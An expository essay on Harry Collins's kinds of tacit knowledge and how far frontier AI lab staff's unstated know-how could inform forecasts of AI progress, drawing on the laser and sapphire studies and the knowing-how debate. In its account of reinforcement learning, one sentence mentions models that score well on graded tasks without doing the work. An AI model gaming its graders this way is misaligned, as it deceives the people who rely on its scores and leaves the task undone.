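# Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge in frontier AI labs

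## What tacit knowledge is and how Collins divides it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people do not or cannot pass on in words, formulas or diagrams. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi put the idea in its best-known form at the start of *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". In his examples, a person can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to explain how, and a swimmer can swim with an entirely wrong theory of what keeps her afloat. The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why people don't put it into words. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of secrecy, habit or circumstance. Somatic tacit knowledge is hard to state because of how human bodies and brains work. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and newcomers acquire it by taking part in the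 group's life.

Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, depend on their staff's tacit knowledge of how to train models, which appears in no paper. How much those staff could help outside forecasters of AI progress by talking freely depends on what sort of thing they know. An engineer may be able to make claims about how models improve, which a forecaster could use at once, or she may simply be good at getting models to train. Researchers have done little fieldwork inside the labs, so most of the evidence is indirect: outsiders' attempts to reproduce published models, experiments on predicting results, and insiders' track records as forecasters.

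### Why Collins begins with the explicit

Polanyi distinguishes what a person attends to from what she relies on while doing so. A cyclist watches the road and relies on many small muscular corrections that she could not list. If she turns her attention to the corrections, she rides worse. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) answered two objections to the idea that people know such things and cannot tell them. The first is that motion studies can identify the muscular acts that make up a skill, so it might seem that someone can tell after all. He replied that the athlete knew how to perform those acts before any study, when she could not have said what they were. The second is that people teach skills successfully. He replied that a teacher's instructions leave a gap that the pupil has to close by his own effort, and that what the pupil discovers in doing so is what the teacher could not tell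 him.

The slogan still leaves the word "can" vague. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether it means that a person cannot tell everything at one particular time, or that nobody could ever tell it. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, first worked out what it is for knowledge to be explicit, and then sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps it from becoming explicit. He had come to the subject through a study of scientists learning to build a new kind of laser, and had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins recalls that he expected the first draft to take about four weeks, but it took two years, partly because neither he nor, as far as he could find, anyone else had a worked-out account of the explicit.

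Collins starts from what he calls strings. A string is any physical thing with an order that someone could interpret, such as ink on a page, sound waves in the air or marks on a beach. Almost every object qualifies. Collins wanted a word with almost no meaning of its own, and later thought "grom" might have been a better choice. He avoided words such as "symbol" and "icon" because they already contain the idea of meaning, so using them would assume part of what he was trying to explain, which is how people make knowledge explicit. On this view a book holds only strings, and knowledge appears when a reader interprets them. Explicit knowledge is therefore knowledge that strings can transfer, at least in part, in the right circumstances. A small child, for example, would learn nothing from a page of equations that a physicist could learn from.

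Collins distinguishes four ways of making something explicit:

- Elaboration: a longer string succeeds where a short one failed, as when a cook adds "until the edges brown" to the instruction "bake".
- Transformation: someone converts a string into another that the receiver can use, for example a coded message into plain English.
- Mechanisation: someone builds a machine that performs the task.
- Explanation: someone gives a scientific account of the causes and effects by which the task gets done.

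Collins includes mechanisation because nobody would build a machine without being able to use and interpret it, a reason he admits his book left out. Without that reason, mechanisation may seem out of place, since running a machine doesn't involve stating anything. He also admits that he didn't derive the list from a theory. He put it together "with a lot of sweat and a pick and shovel" and cannot say why it has four entries rather than three or five.

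### Relational, somatic and collective

Collins grades the three kinds of tacit knowledge by how hard they are to make explicit. He calls relational tacit knowledge weak, somatic medium and collective strong.

Relational tacit knowledge is, in Collins's words, tacit "for no deep reason". The holder may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a listener needs to hear (Collins calls this second case "mismatched saliences"). She could state any piece of it once she saw the need, so it can be made explicit a bit at a time. But Collins and Thorne (2026) point out in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that as long as a science is advancing, new practices keep entering it by word of mouth before anybody writes them down.

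Critics have doubted whether relational tacit knowledge belongs in Collins's scheme. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, calls it "an interloper". He argues that if one person knows something and fails to mention it to another, the first has explicit knowledge and the second is ignorant, so neither has tacit knowledge. This objection is stronger when the holder could state the fact on request than when she has never put it into words, even for herself. Collins's practical reply to both cases is that until somebody states the knowledge, an outsider can get it only by spending time with people who have it, as with the other kinds. Zwart, in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge*, also questions how Collins defines and names the relational kind, and recommends that anyone who describes knowledge as tacit or explicit should specify for whom and when. This advice suits a company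 whose employees may all know something that no outsider does.

Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the limits and powers of human bodies and brains. Collins's example, which Thornton discusses at length, is typing. Skilled typists slow down when they think about where the keys are. A machine that scans print and retypes it does not slow down in this way and could work faster than any of them. Collins concludes that typists are unable to work from stated rules because of human limits, and that science or engineering could spell out everything in typing itself.

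Collins thinks the difficulty goes deeper with collective tacit knowledge. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute with a greeting. A soldier who repeats the movements of a salute has saluted again, but someone who repeats the movements of a greeting in a different setting may come across as hostile, mad, foreign or joking, because a greeting has to change with the social situation. Collins calls the salute a mimeomorphic action and the greeting a polimorphic one. A rulebook for greetings would have to cover every situation, and its rules would need further rules about when they hold. Collins takes this argument from Wittgenstein. One of his illustrations is the series 2, 4, 6, 8, which an English speaker continues with "10, 12, 14, 16" in a classroom and with "who do we appreciate?" at a sports ground. People know which continuation is right because they have lived among others who do it. In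 Collins's view, the knowledge is located in the society, and individuals draw on it.

That last step is disputed. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* traces it to an old philosophical confusion between what logic requires and what is true of actual groups, and argues that a social account of how people come to understand one another explains the same facts without anything collective. For a study of laboratories, this philosophical difference matters less in practice, because on both accounts a person learns these things from other people.

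Collins holds that relational and somatic tacit knowledge can in principle become explicit and that collective tacit knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee". He thinks no series of small steps from present knowledge would make it explicit, but he allows that some genius may come up with a scientific explanation of the social tomorrow. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepts that language models might one day understand speech and recognise objects well enough to acquire the equivalent of a child's early socialisation. Two years later, Collins and Thorne went a little further. They argued that language models miss the spoken exchanges in which small groups of experts form their judgments, but on whether models that handle speech could master more of this tacit knowledge, they wrote that "the potential is there". The models whose answers they tabulate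 date from early 2025, and they concede that later developments could overtake the argument, so their line between what machines can and cannot pick up is best read as an estimate made at that time.

### Riding a bicycle

Cycling is the standard example in this literature, and it shows why one activity can involve several kinds of tacit knowledge at once. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave a formula for keeping upright. When the bicycle tips by an angle α, the rider must steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, with a radius r proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle:

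r ∝ v²/α

Wertheim's letter *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding* (2007) gives the missing constant. Steering towards the lean sends bicycle and rider round a circle, and the force that would have toppled them bends their path instead. Setting the turning effects equal gives R = v²/(g sin A), where A is the lean and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For small leans, sin A is close to A in radians, so this agrees with Polanyi's version. At 5 metres per second, an ordinary cycling speed, a lean of 10 degrees requires a curve with a radius of about 15 metres. At half that speed, the radius must be less than 4 metres, which helps explain why a slow bicycle needs such large movements of the handlebars.

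No one learns to ride a bicycle from this formula. Polanyi called such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly", and the rider has too little time to apply it. By a rough calculation that treats bicycle and rider as a weight balanced one metre above the ground, an uncorrected lean grows nearly threefold about every third of a second. Within that time, the rider would have to measure the lean and the speed, work out the radius and turn the handlebars, over and over. In a 2010 magazine article, Collins observed that a robot with much faster reactions might manage this, and concluded that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". The formula explains the balancing, and the robot would mechanise it. Collins also mentions cycling on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's. A tilting bicycle would fall more slowly there, and a rider might have time to apply the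 rule deliberately. The knowledge is somatic because the obstacle is the speed of human nerves. Thornton objects that this describes the task of balancing and doesn't make the rider's own knowledge any less tacit.

Collins distinguishes balancing on a bicycle from riding it in traffic, which he assigns to collective tacit knowledge. When a car slows near a side road, a cyclist has to judge whether the driver is giving way or looking for a house number, and what counts as pushing in varies from city to city. The example is dated because driverless taxis, trained on enormous records of how people drive, now carry passengers through city traffic. Their success doesn't necessarily refute Collins, who could answer that the machines rely on the social understanding of the drivers in the records. But it does mean that a machine can learn to act on some collective knowledge without anyone writing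 down the rules.

Cycling also involves relational tacit knowledge. If a parent forgets to mention that a bicycle is steadier at speed, the child has to learn this by trial and error, even though the parent could have explained it in one sentence.

### Why the kinds are hard to tell apart

The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together in the same piece of work, so most jobs can't be filed under just one. When a reviewer of Collins's book gave the skill of a master craftsman as an instance of relational knowledge, Collins replied that this was "quite wrong". He uses the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of what the baker does with dough, including things the baker could never have described. Collins argues that it cannot take over the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the people who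 make and eat the bread.

In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, Henry finds all three kinds in a single visit to a doctor. A patient with a rash has waited too long to be seen, and the doctor has not noticed that she is annoyed. This knowledge is relational, because she could have told him. She cannot say exactly when the rash began, because it follows tiny shifts in temperature and antibodies that people cannot feel but an instrument could record. This knowledge is somatic. She came only because she thought the rash was bad enough to need a doctor, and that judgment is collective, because it relies on a standard that differs between cultures and is not in any diagnostic chart. Henry adds that the boundaries between the kinds are not always clear or fixed.

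The person involved can't tell the kinds of tacit knowledge apart by introspection either, which Collins thinks is why nobody had separated them earlier. A fact that a colleague forgot to mention and a skill that no one could put into words look the same to a learner, because in both cases the written instructions fail and working beside someone who can do the job helps. The need for personal contact is therefore weak evidence about which kind of knowledge is missing. To find out, someone has to try to make the knowledge explicit and see how far the attempt gets.

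### How a frontier lab trains a model

The know-how of frontier labs concerns a fairly standard sequence of work. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts the parameters, which start out random and so give worthless predictions.

Teams first gather text and code from the web, books and licensed archives, and increasingly from other models that generate training material. They remove spam and duplicates and decide how much of each kind of data to use, since extra mathematics, for example, may make a model better at mathematics but worse at other things. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

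In pretraining, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens from the tokens before it. The loss measures its prediction error, so lower is better. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and staff watch the average. If the model gave the right token a probability of one in four, the loss on that token is 1.39; at one in two it is 0.69. An untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over 100,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 11.5. After each batch of text, the software nudges every parameter in the direction it calculates will lower the loss. Researchers choose the learning rate, which sets the size of the nudge. If the rate is too high, the loss can shoot up, and if it is too low, the lab pays for computing time in which the model learns little.

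A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model to data or rewards on a large set of processors. The largest runs use many thousands of processors for weeks or months. Infrastructure engineers divide the work among the machines, deal with the ones that break, and periodically save copies of the model so that a run can resume from before a fault.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be software that runs tests, another model or a person. The staff who build these tasks also have to watch for models that score well without doing the work. At every stage, evaluators test the model on problems that were not in the training data, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and report to the people who decide whether to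 release it.

A recipe is the full set of choices that produces a model: the data, the model design, the settings and the order of steps. Researchers settle many of these choices with ablations, experiments that add or remove one component to measure its effect. To test a new filter for duplicate web pages, a researcher might train two small models that differ only in the filter and compare their losses. The lab cannot afford a full-size run for every question, so she must judge whether the difference will hold in a model a thousand times larger. Research leads decide which findings go into the next big run and how much computing time each team receives.

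All three kinds of tacit knowledge could turn up in an hour of work on a large training run. Suppose the loss jumps halfway through. An engineer remembers that a damaged batch of data caused a similar jump the year before, which she never wrote down (relational). A colleague looks at the curve and feels that its shape is wrong before he can say why (somatic). The group must then decide whether to let the run continue or go back to a saved copy, relying on a sense its members have built up together of what a healthy run looks like (collective).

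Any of this knowledge might save the run, but a forecaster needs a testable statement about what future models will be able to do, when, or at what cost. The engineer's memory of the damaged batch is a statement, though a narrow one. It is less clear whether the colleague's eye for curves or the group's sense of a healthy run contains a claim about the future that someone could extract and test, or only helps them do their work.

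## What unspoken knowledge needs before it can support a forecast

To support a forecast, a lab engineer's statement must be testable, meaning that some possible result would count against it. Almost any result would fit "Good data matters a great deal", but a training run could disprove "Further cleaning of the data will lower the loss by less than one per cent". The statement must also bear on future events. A report that last year's largest run lost nine days to faulty network switches may be true, but it is little help in predicting next year's models unless the forecaster also has reason to think that such faults become more common as labs add processors.

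He also needs a reason to trust the claim. The engineer may be able to give him evidence, such as measurements from ten earlier runs. If she can't, her record may serve instead, just as people rely on a barometer without knowing how it works. For that, someone must have written down her earlier claims before the results came in and then counted how many were right.

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether knowing how to do something (knowing-how) is a form of knowing that a claim is true (knowing-that). If it is, every skilled engineer already holds claims that a patient interviewer might draw out.

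### Whether a skill consists of known facts

The best-known argument against this idea is in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), by the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He imagines a clever chess player telling a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't think of the right maxim when he needs it or can't see how to apply it. Giving him a further maxim about when to use the others won't help, since he can misapply that one too.

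Ryle turns this into a regress. If an act were intelligent only when the person first considered a suitable rule, nobody could ever begin, because considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly and would need an earlier act of considering. In a second version, taken from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. According to Ryle, he lacks the ability to make the step, and no extra fact will supply it.

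Ryle also rejects the compromise, attractive to anyone planning to interview engineers, that skilled people know the rules "implicitly" and have merely never formulated them. He calls this a "shuffle", because someone could have all that implicit knowledge and still perform like a fool. He does allow that one can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. For example, people argued competently before Aristotle, and logicians later worked out formulas for what they had been doing. On Ryle's view, then, a careful study of good engineers might produce true statements about why their methods work, but the engineers need not have known those statements beforehand.

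In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view that Ryle had attacked, which he called intellectualism. They argued partly from grammar. "Hannah knows where the station is" means that she knows the answer to a question, and that answer is a proposition, something true or false. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" seems to have the same structure. She knows the answer to the question of how she could ride one if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to do it. Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, rejects part of their theory but takes this argument seriously. Its premises come from standard work on syntax and meaning that is unrelated to skill, so a critic has to show which premise is false or where the reasoning fails.

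Intellectualists reply to the regress that people can act on what they know without first considering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts Carl Ginet's example of someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing. She acts on her knowledge that this opens the door, without going over it in her mind. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, argues that people think otherwise because they falsely assume that knowing a fact inherently involves contemplating it. This reply works against the version of the regress in which thought must come before every act, but it does much less to address the case of the chess player who has all the facts and still cannot play.

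A non-swimmer presents the same difficulty for Stanley and Williamson. Her instructor points to someone in the pool and tells her, truly, that she could swim that way too. She believes him, so she now knows that this is a way for her to swim, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the water.

Stanley and Williamson answer with a second condition. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their full definition, which comes to this. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some relevant way *w* such that:

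- she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and
- she thinks of this proposition under a "practical mode of presentation".

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A man who glimpses himself in a shop mirror may believe that "that man's" trousers are on fire without believing that his own are, although both thoughts are about the same man. Stanley and Williamson hold that the swimmer likewise has a practical mode of presentation for a way of swimming, which the woman at the poolside lacks.

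Critics find this notion obscure, and some suspect that it brings back the skill it should explain. Glick considers a pianist who can think of an intricate passage as "these movements" while she plays it. He points out that she can think this because she has learned to play the passage, so the thought may result from her know-how rather than be part of it. Carlotta Pavese, who defends intellectualism, compares practical thinking to a computer program that divides a task into steps the machine can already carry out. On her account, anyone who represents a task in this way can perform it. The dispute continued in Rusu's *Practical Modes of Presentation* (2025), which describes a footballer who knows that kicking the ball in such-and-such a way is a way to score, but who may not know how to score.

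A forecaster can leave the question open, because he would gain little even if Stanley and Williamson were right. Take an engineer who can stabilize a failing training run. On their view she knows a true proposition, which she might express as "this is a way to keep a run stable". But "this" refers to what she is doing at her keyboard, so a forecaster who copies the sentence into a notebook has not recorded her method. The theory doesn't give him a fuller description of it either. A reviewer of Stanley's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarked that it contains "surprisingly little about what ways are".

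If someone wrote the engineer's method down in full, the forecaster would learn that a certain procedure keeps runs stable, but he would still need to connect this to what future models will be able to do. He may do better with a fact about the engineer, for instance that her team can keep a run stable on 100,000 processors. Anyone who has seen the team's results can state and check this without understanding the skill. It might matter a good deal to a forecast if other labs have failed at that size.

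### The laser with the short top lead

Ryle, Stanley and Williamson all discuss people who know how to do something. The philosopher Tim Thornton describes a case in which it is doubtful that anyone knew the important thing in any sense, taken from the study of laser builders that first led Collins to tacit knowledge. The laser needs a very sudden electrical discharge, so one of its wires, the top lead, has to be short. A longer wire has more inductance, which slows changes in current. Early builders did not necessarily know this. They copied lasers that worked, and their leads were short because the originals' were. Collins used the example to show that "I may not know what I know".

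In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton objects that the example may be tacit but is hardly knowledge, because the builders were not responding to the length of the wire. Their leads came out short because they were copying, and they would have copied a scratch on the casing too. More generally, he argues that anyone who describes something as tacit knowledge has to show both that it is tacit and that somebody knows it, which is difficult. The more they insist that nobody can put it into words, the less clear it is that anything is known, but if they spell out what is known, they risk making it explicit.

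Collins could fairly answer that the builders knew how to make the laser, and that using a short top lead was part of how they made it. But a visitor who asked them about the lead would have learned nothing, however frank they were. To discover that its length mattered, someone had to vary the length and watch the laser fail, or work out the effect of the inductance. A group can therefore succeed reliably because of a fact that none of its members could report.

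Thornton argues that Collins's whole scheme, like his account of cycling, describes tasks when it should describe what people know about them. A skilled typist, a beginner hunting for each letter and a typing machine may all produce the same page. Thornton suggests that the typist has tacit knowledge of where the keys are, the beginner has explicit knowledge and the machine has none. Collins concentrates on the process they share. Thornton complains that this produces "action at a distance", since whether a typist's knowledge counts as fully tacit can depend on whether an engineer somewhere else has built a machine to do her job.

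Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, offers an alternative account of tacit knowledge as practical knowledge that a person can express only in a particular situation, to people able to follow the demonstration. His example is a cook who makes béchamel sauce by eye. She keeps adding milk and watching how quickly the sauce stiffens again, and stops when a last splash will give the right thickness by the time she serves it. She has concepts for all this, but to express them she has to point to "that degree of stiffness". Another cook might make exactly the same movements by following a recipe. Thornton says that Collins would treat the two cooks alike, although they know different things.

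Two engineers in a lab may start their runs with the same learning rate, one because she has tried the alternatives and the other because he found the number in an old file. The runs will go equally well, but only the first engineer can tell a forecaster what would probably happen at twice the rate, or why a rival using a different rate is likely to have trouble.

Collins contributed an essay, *Refining the Tacit* (2013), to the same journal issue as Thornton's criticism. He also answered the general kind of objection in two exchanges with other critics. In the first, which came before Thornton's article, he said that if he can ride a bicycle then he knows how to ride one, whether or not he knows how he does it. He thought philosophers puzzle over whether the tacit can be knowledge because they start from a definition of knowing with "its roots in the explicit". He wanted to analyse knowledge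 as "stuff" that passes between people, but he also held that only humans know things, and he admitted that there was "something not quite squared-away there".

Collins (2016), in *Knowledge and what it says on the tin*, tried to reconcile the idea that knowledge is located in society with the idea that only people know. He compared knowledge to paint and societies to the tins that hold it. A person dipped in several tins comes out coloured by each, for example as an English speaker, a cricketer and a physicist, but the paint has no visible colour until it is on somebody. This account suits a sociologist who wants to follow an ability from one laboratory to another, since the short leads did travel with the ability to build the laser. It does not answer Thornton's objection that nobody knew the leads had to be short. That objection is decisive for a forecaster, who depends on what some person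 can assert and defend.

### Four cases in a lab

These arguments distinguish four situations that can look the same from outside a lab, because in each one the staff succeed at something and have published nothing about how they do it.

Some unspoken knowledge is a claim that a staff member could state but hasn't. Suppose a researcher has found in five experiments that adding machine-written code to the training data helps small models a great deal and large ones hardly at all. She hasn't published this, perhaps because her employer forbids it or because nobody outside has asked. A forecaster only needs her to disclose the finding before he can use it. He might then lower his estimate of how much the next generation of models will gain from such data, and he could ask about the model sizes and the spread of the results to judge how far to trust the finding.

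Talking to a lab's staff cannot reveal a fact that their work depends on but none of them has noticed. Suppose a team begins every run with a settings file inherited from an older model. One line in the file makes the learning rate rise slowly over the first few thousand steps, which happens to prevent large runs from collapsing. No one has ever changed that line. The team could discover its importance with an ablation, by training without the slow rise, but has no reason to use computing time on the test. A forecaster who extrapolates from the lab's past progress is relying on that line without knowing it. If the team moves to new processors and writes a new file, its progress may stall for a reason that no insider could have warned the forecaster about.

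Skilled people can sometimes make predictions without being able to explain them. A researcher might glance at the first few hours of a loss curve and say that the run will fail within the week. By the end of the week, everyone will know whether she was right. A forecaster who wants to use her prediction lacks only her reasons, and can rely on the record of her earlier predictions instead.

Poultry farmers have long relied on a skill of this kind to sort chicks by sex as soon as possible after hatching, when the visible signs are very slight. Thornton reports that after four to six weeks of training, a newly qualified chick-sexer can sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95 per cent accuracy. With years of practice, the rate rises to between 1,000 and 1,400 an hour and the accuracy to 98 per cent. Thornton thinks the common claim that chick-sexers cannot explain how they do it is exaggerated,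 since the underlying theory is simple and many learners start with diagrams, which they later outgrow. Whether or not chick-sexers can explain their method, a farmer can check their accuracy by counting the mistakes once the chicks have grown.

Total scores can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. Suppose that 10 of every 100 training runs fail, and that the researcher predicts failure for 8 of those 10 and for 9 of the 90 that succeed. Of her 17 warnings, 8 are right, so a run she warns about has about a 47 per cent chance of failing, compared with 10 per cent for runs overall. Yet she is right about only 89 runs in total, while a colleague who always predicts success is right about 90, even though the colleague's predictions don't help identify which runs will fail. Experiments in which researchers predict results before anyone has them can measure such judgment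 more fairly.

A good record is also limited to the conditions in which someone earned it. Thornton mentions Polynesian navigators who could cross two or three hundred miles of open sea in small canoes, in almost any weather, but only in the waters and winds of their own region. Similarly, a researcher who is excellent at judging loss curves for one model design may do no better than chance on a new design. She learned from thousands of curves and saw within days how each run ended. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting what AI will be able to do in five years, so her record with curves is weak evidence about her five-year forecasts.

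Other skills produce only action. When a run stalls, an experienced engineer may get it going again by changing one thing, watching the logs, changing another and stopping when the numbers look right to her. She could demonstrate this to someone beside her, but she never makes a prediction that anyone could write down and score. A forecaster can still learn from her results, for example that the lab recovers from most faults within a day, and allow for shorter delays. But he learns this from the lab's records and doesn't need her to explain her work.

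### How the cases cut across Collins's kinds

Classifying tacit knowledge into Collins's three kinds doesn't show what a forecaster would gain if people put it into words. A claim that someone holds but hasn't stated is always relational, but much relational knowledge is of other sorts. Collins says that much of what the laser builders passed on was relational. One sentence about the top lead would have made that part explicit, but at first nobody could have said it. Other relational knowledge consists of instructions, such as which machines to restart first after a power cut. An engineer could write these down in five minutes, but they wouldn't help a forecaster predict anything about future models.

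Somatic knowledge may be more useful, though only some of it leads to predictions that a forecaster can score. A researcher's eye for loss curves leads to such predictions, unlike an engineer's quickness at the keyboard.

Collective knowledge divides in a similar way. A research group may have a shared sense of when a result is too good to be true. When the group doubts a result, it is in effect predicting that the result will not hold up in a larger model, which someone can check. Its shared sense of how bluntly to criticise a colleague's work helps the group run well but predicts nothing. The group may also have habits that succeed for reasons no member has identified, such as always repeating an experiment on a second type of processor.

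A single judgment can belong to two of Collins's kinds. Suppose someone in a meeting dislikes the look of a curve and expects the run to fail, but keeps quiet because the meeting is running late. His grounds are somatic, but his prediction is relational, because a colleague could get it by asking him what he thinks will happen.

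## Relational knowledge that lab staff could state but do not

Relational knowledge can be hard for a forecaster to get, even though it looks like the easiest kind, because experts often don't see what a visitor doesn't know, and the visitor doesn't know what to ask. Collins studied two groups of physicists who had this difficulty, laser builders in the early 1970s and teams in the late 1990s that were trying to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings.

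The laser builders were copying the TEA laser, which produces its beam from carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. Collins found no laboratory that had built a working one from written sources alone. The successful builders had all been in contact with someone who already had one running. In his 1971 master's dissertation, Collins compared the process to learning a new language and contrasted it with gathering separate bits of information. His later view that much of what they learned was relational suggests that a good deal of it consisted of such bits. He admits that his earlier writings did not distinguish the three kinds of tacit knowledge. The laser study is therefore good evidence that the papers left something out, though it is poor evidence of how much of that could have been written in a letter.

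### The sapphire measurements

In his later study, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, recorded the missing items one by one. Physicists who design detectors for gravitational waves wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a very long time when struck. Such a material rings at a very pure tone, so its vibrations are less likely to get mixed up with the signal. The quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. By the usual definition, a crystal that vibrates f times a second loses half its amplitude in the time

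t = Q ln 2 / (πf)

The samples vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the vibration takes about 37 minutes to halve if Q is 4 × 10⁸, and less than five minutes if Q is 5 × 10⁷.

For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured much more than 5 × 10⁷, an eighth of the Russian figure. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results. Another possibility was that the Russians had better crystals, because their early work on sapphire was for cruise missile guidance systems. Braginsky's team apparently did nothing to clear this up.

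In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a piece of Russian sapphire, which the Glasgow physicists hung in 20 different ways over three weeks without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

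He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece. In mid-June, after a 90-hour week in the laboratory, the group measured a Q above 10⁸, the first in the West. They then got a similar result from American-grown sapphire, so the result did not depend on Russian crystals. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

### What the visits passed on

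To measure Q, the physicists hang a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread and clamp the ends of the thread above it. They pump the air out of the chamber, set the crystal vibrating with an electric field and use a laser to track how the vibration decays. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the vibration decay faster, so the measured Q is too low.

Several of Checkhov's habits saved time. The Glasgow group had pumped for two and a half hours before every run. He halved that by accepting a vacuum ten or a hundred times poorer, and used the best vacuum only for the final measurement. He also hung the crystal on a very short thread, whereas the Glasgow group had used threads about as long as those planned for the full-scale detectors. The natural frequencies of a short thread are further apart, so it is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal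 and drain its energy.

The time saved mattered because Checkhov needed so many runs. The Glasgow physicists used to be tempted to accept a Q if they got it several times in a morning. Checkhov would go on for days, changing one thing after another by tiny amounts, before he believed such a figure. The leader of the Glasgow group told Collins that they had mainly learned patience.

Glasgow had used steel piano wire, but Checkhov brought his own fine Chinese silk thread, because the Russians had found that other silks gave lower Qs. Tungsten wire could roughly double the Q, but nobody could describe how much polishing it needed, so he kept it for the end. The silk thread also had to be greasy. With too much grease the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. Checkhov rubbed lard into a thicker thread, wiped it, and hung the crystal in it to leave a faint ring of fat.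 Then he rehung the crystal with the fine thread sitting in the ring. At other times he drew the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that only some of them had the right skin. Their notebooks include entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

Two of these points were already in print. Braginsky and his co-authors had written in a book that a fatty film mattered, and had suggested pork fat. A drawing in the book showed a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a schematic diagram. Western physicists could have read both facts without learning how much depended on them. An AI forecaster may have the same problem when reading a long technical report in which one sentence about data or settings matters far more than the rest.

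### Five reasons why knowledge goes unsaid

In the sapphire paper, Collins divided what people pass on by personal contact into five sub-kinds.

| Sub-kind | Why nobody states it | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps it back, or a journal has no room for it | The poorer vacuum in trial runs |
| Mismatched salience | The holder doesn't realise that the other person needs it, and the other person doesn't know to ask | The very short thread |
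| Ostensive | Words can't convey it, but pointing, demonstrating or feeling can | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognised | The holder does it without realising that it matters | Some details of thread and clamp |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | None, because both groups already shared the language of physics |

He was unsure how to classify some of the examples. The vacuum and the thread length could each belong to either of the first two sub-kinds, and he put the grease under three.

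In his 2010 book, Collins kept the first four sub-kinds as varieties of relational knowledge. He added knowledge that would take too much work to spell out, such as a storeman's memory of where everything is in a large warehouse. He dropped uncognised knowledge from the list because abilities such as speech belong with the somatic and collective kinds.

AI labs sometimes conceal knowledge they could state. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 gave the number of parameters, 175 billion, and the share of each source in the training data. Three years later, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 omitted both, along with the hardware and the training method, citing competition and safety.

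PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017 and many labs later used for reinforcement learning, illustrates both mismatched salience and unrecognised knowledge. Its designers presented one central idea, a limit on how far each update could change the model's behaviour. Their code also used smaller techniques, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate, which the paper treated as minor or did not mention. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues switched these techniques on and off in simulated robot tasks and found that they accounted for most of PPO's advantage over an earlier method. A reader of the 2017 paper would have asked PPO's designers about the limit on updates rather than the smaller techniques, and the designers might well have focused on the limit in their answers too.

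Ostensive knowledge is harder to document because it leaves little trace in writing. A possible example comes from Apple's accusation that OpenAI obtained its hardware secrets. Techopedia reports that Apple's complaint describes job interviews with "show and tell" sessions involving Apple hardware. If this happened, someone who handled a part could have learned things about its finish or fit that a drawing would not convey. Model training has no comparable physical object, but a researcher can point to a stretch of a loss curve on a colleague's screen.

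Mismatched salience may make even a willing engineer's answers unhelpful to a forecaster. The forecaster would do better to watch the engineer work for a day, or to send an interviewer who has trained models.

### How difficult work becomes routine

Collins describes four ways that a procedure only a few people can carry out becomes ordinary. In the first, people meet, and one learns what was obvious to the other. The Glasgow researchers learned about the short thread this way, and the same route works for concealed, mismatched and ostensive knowledge.

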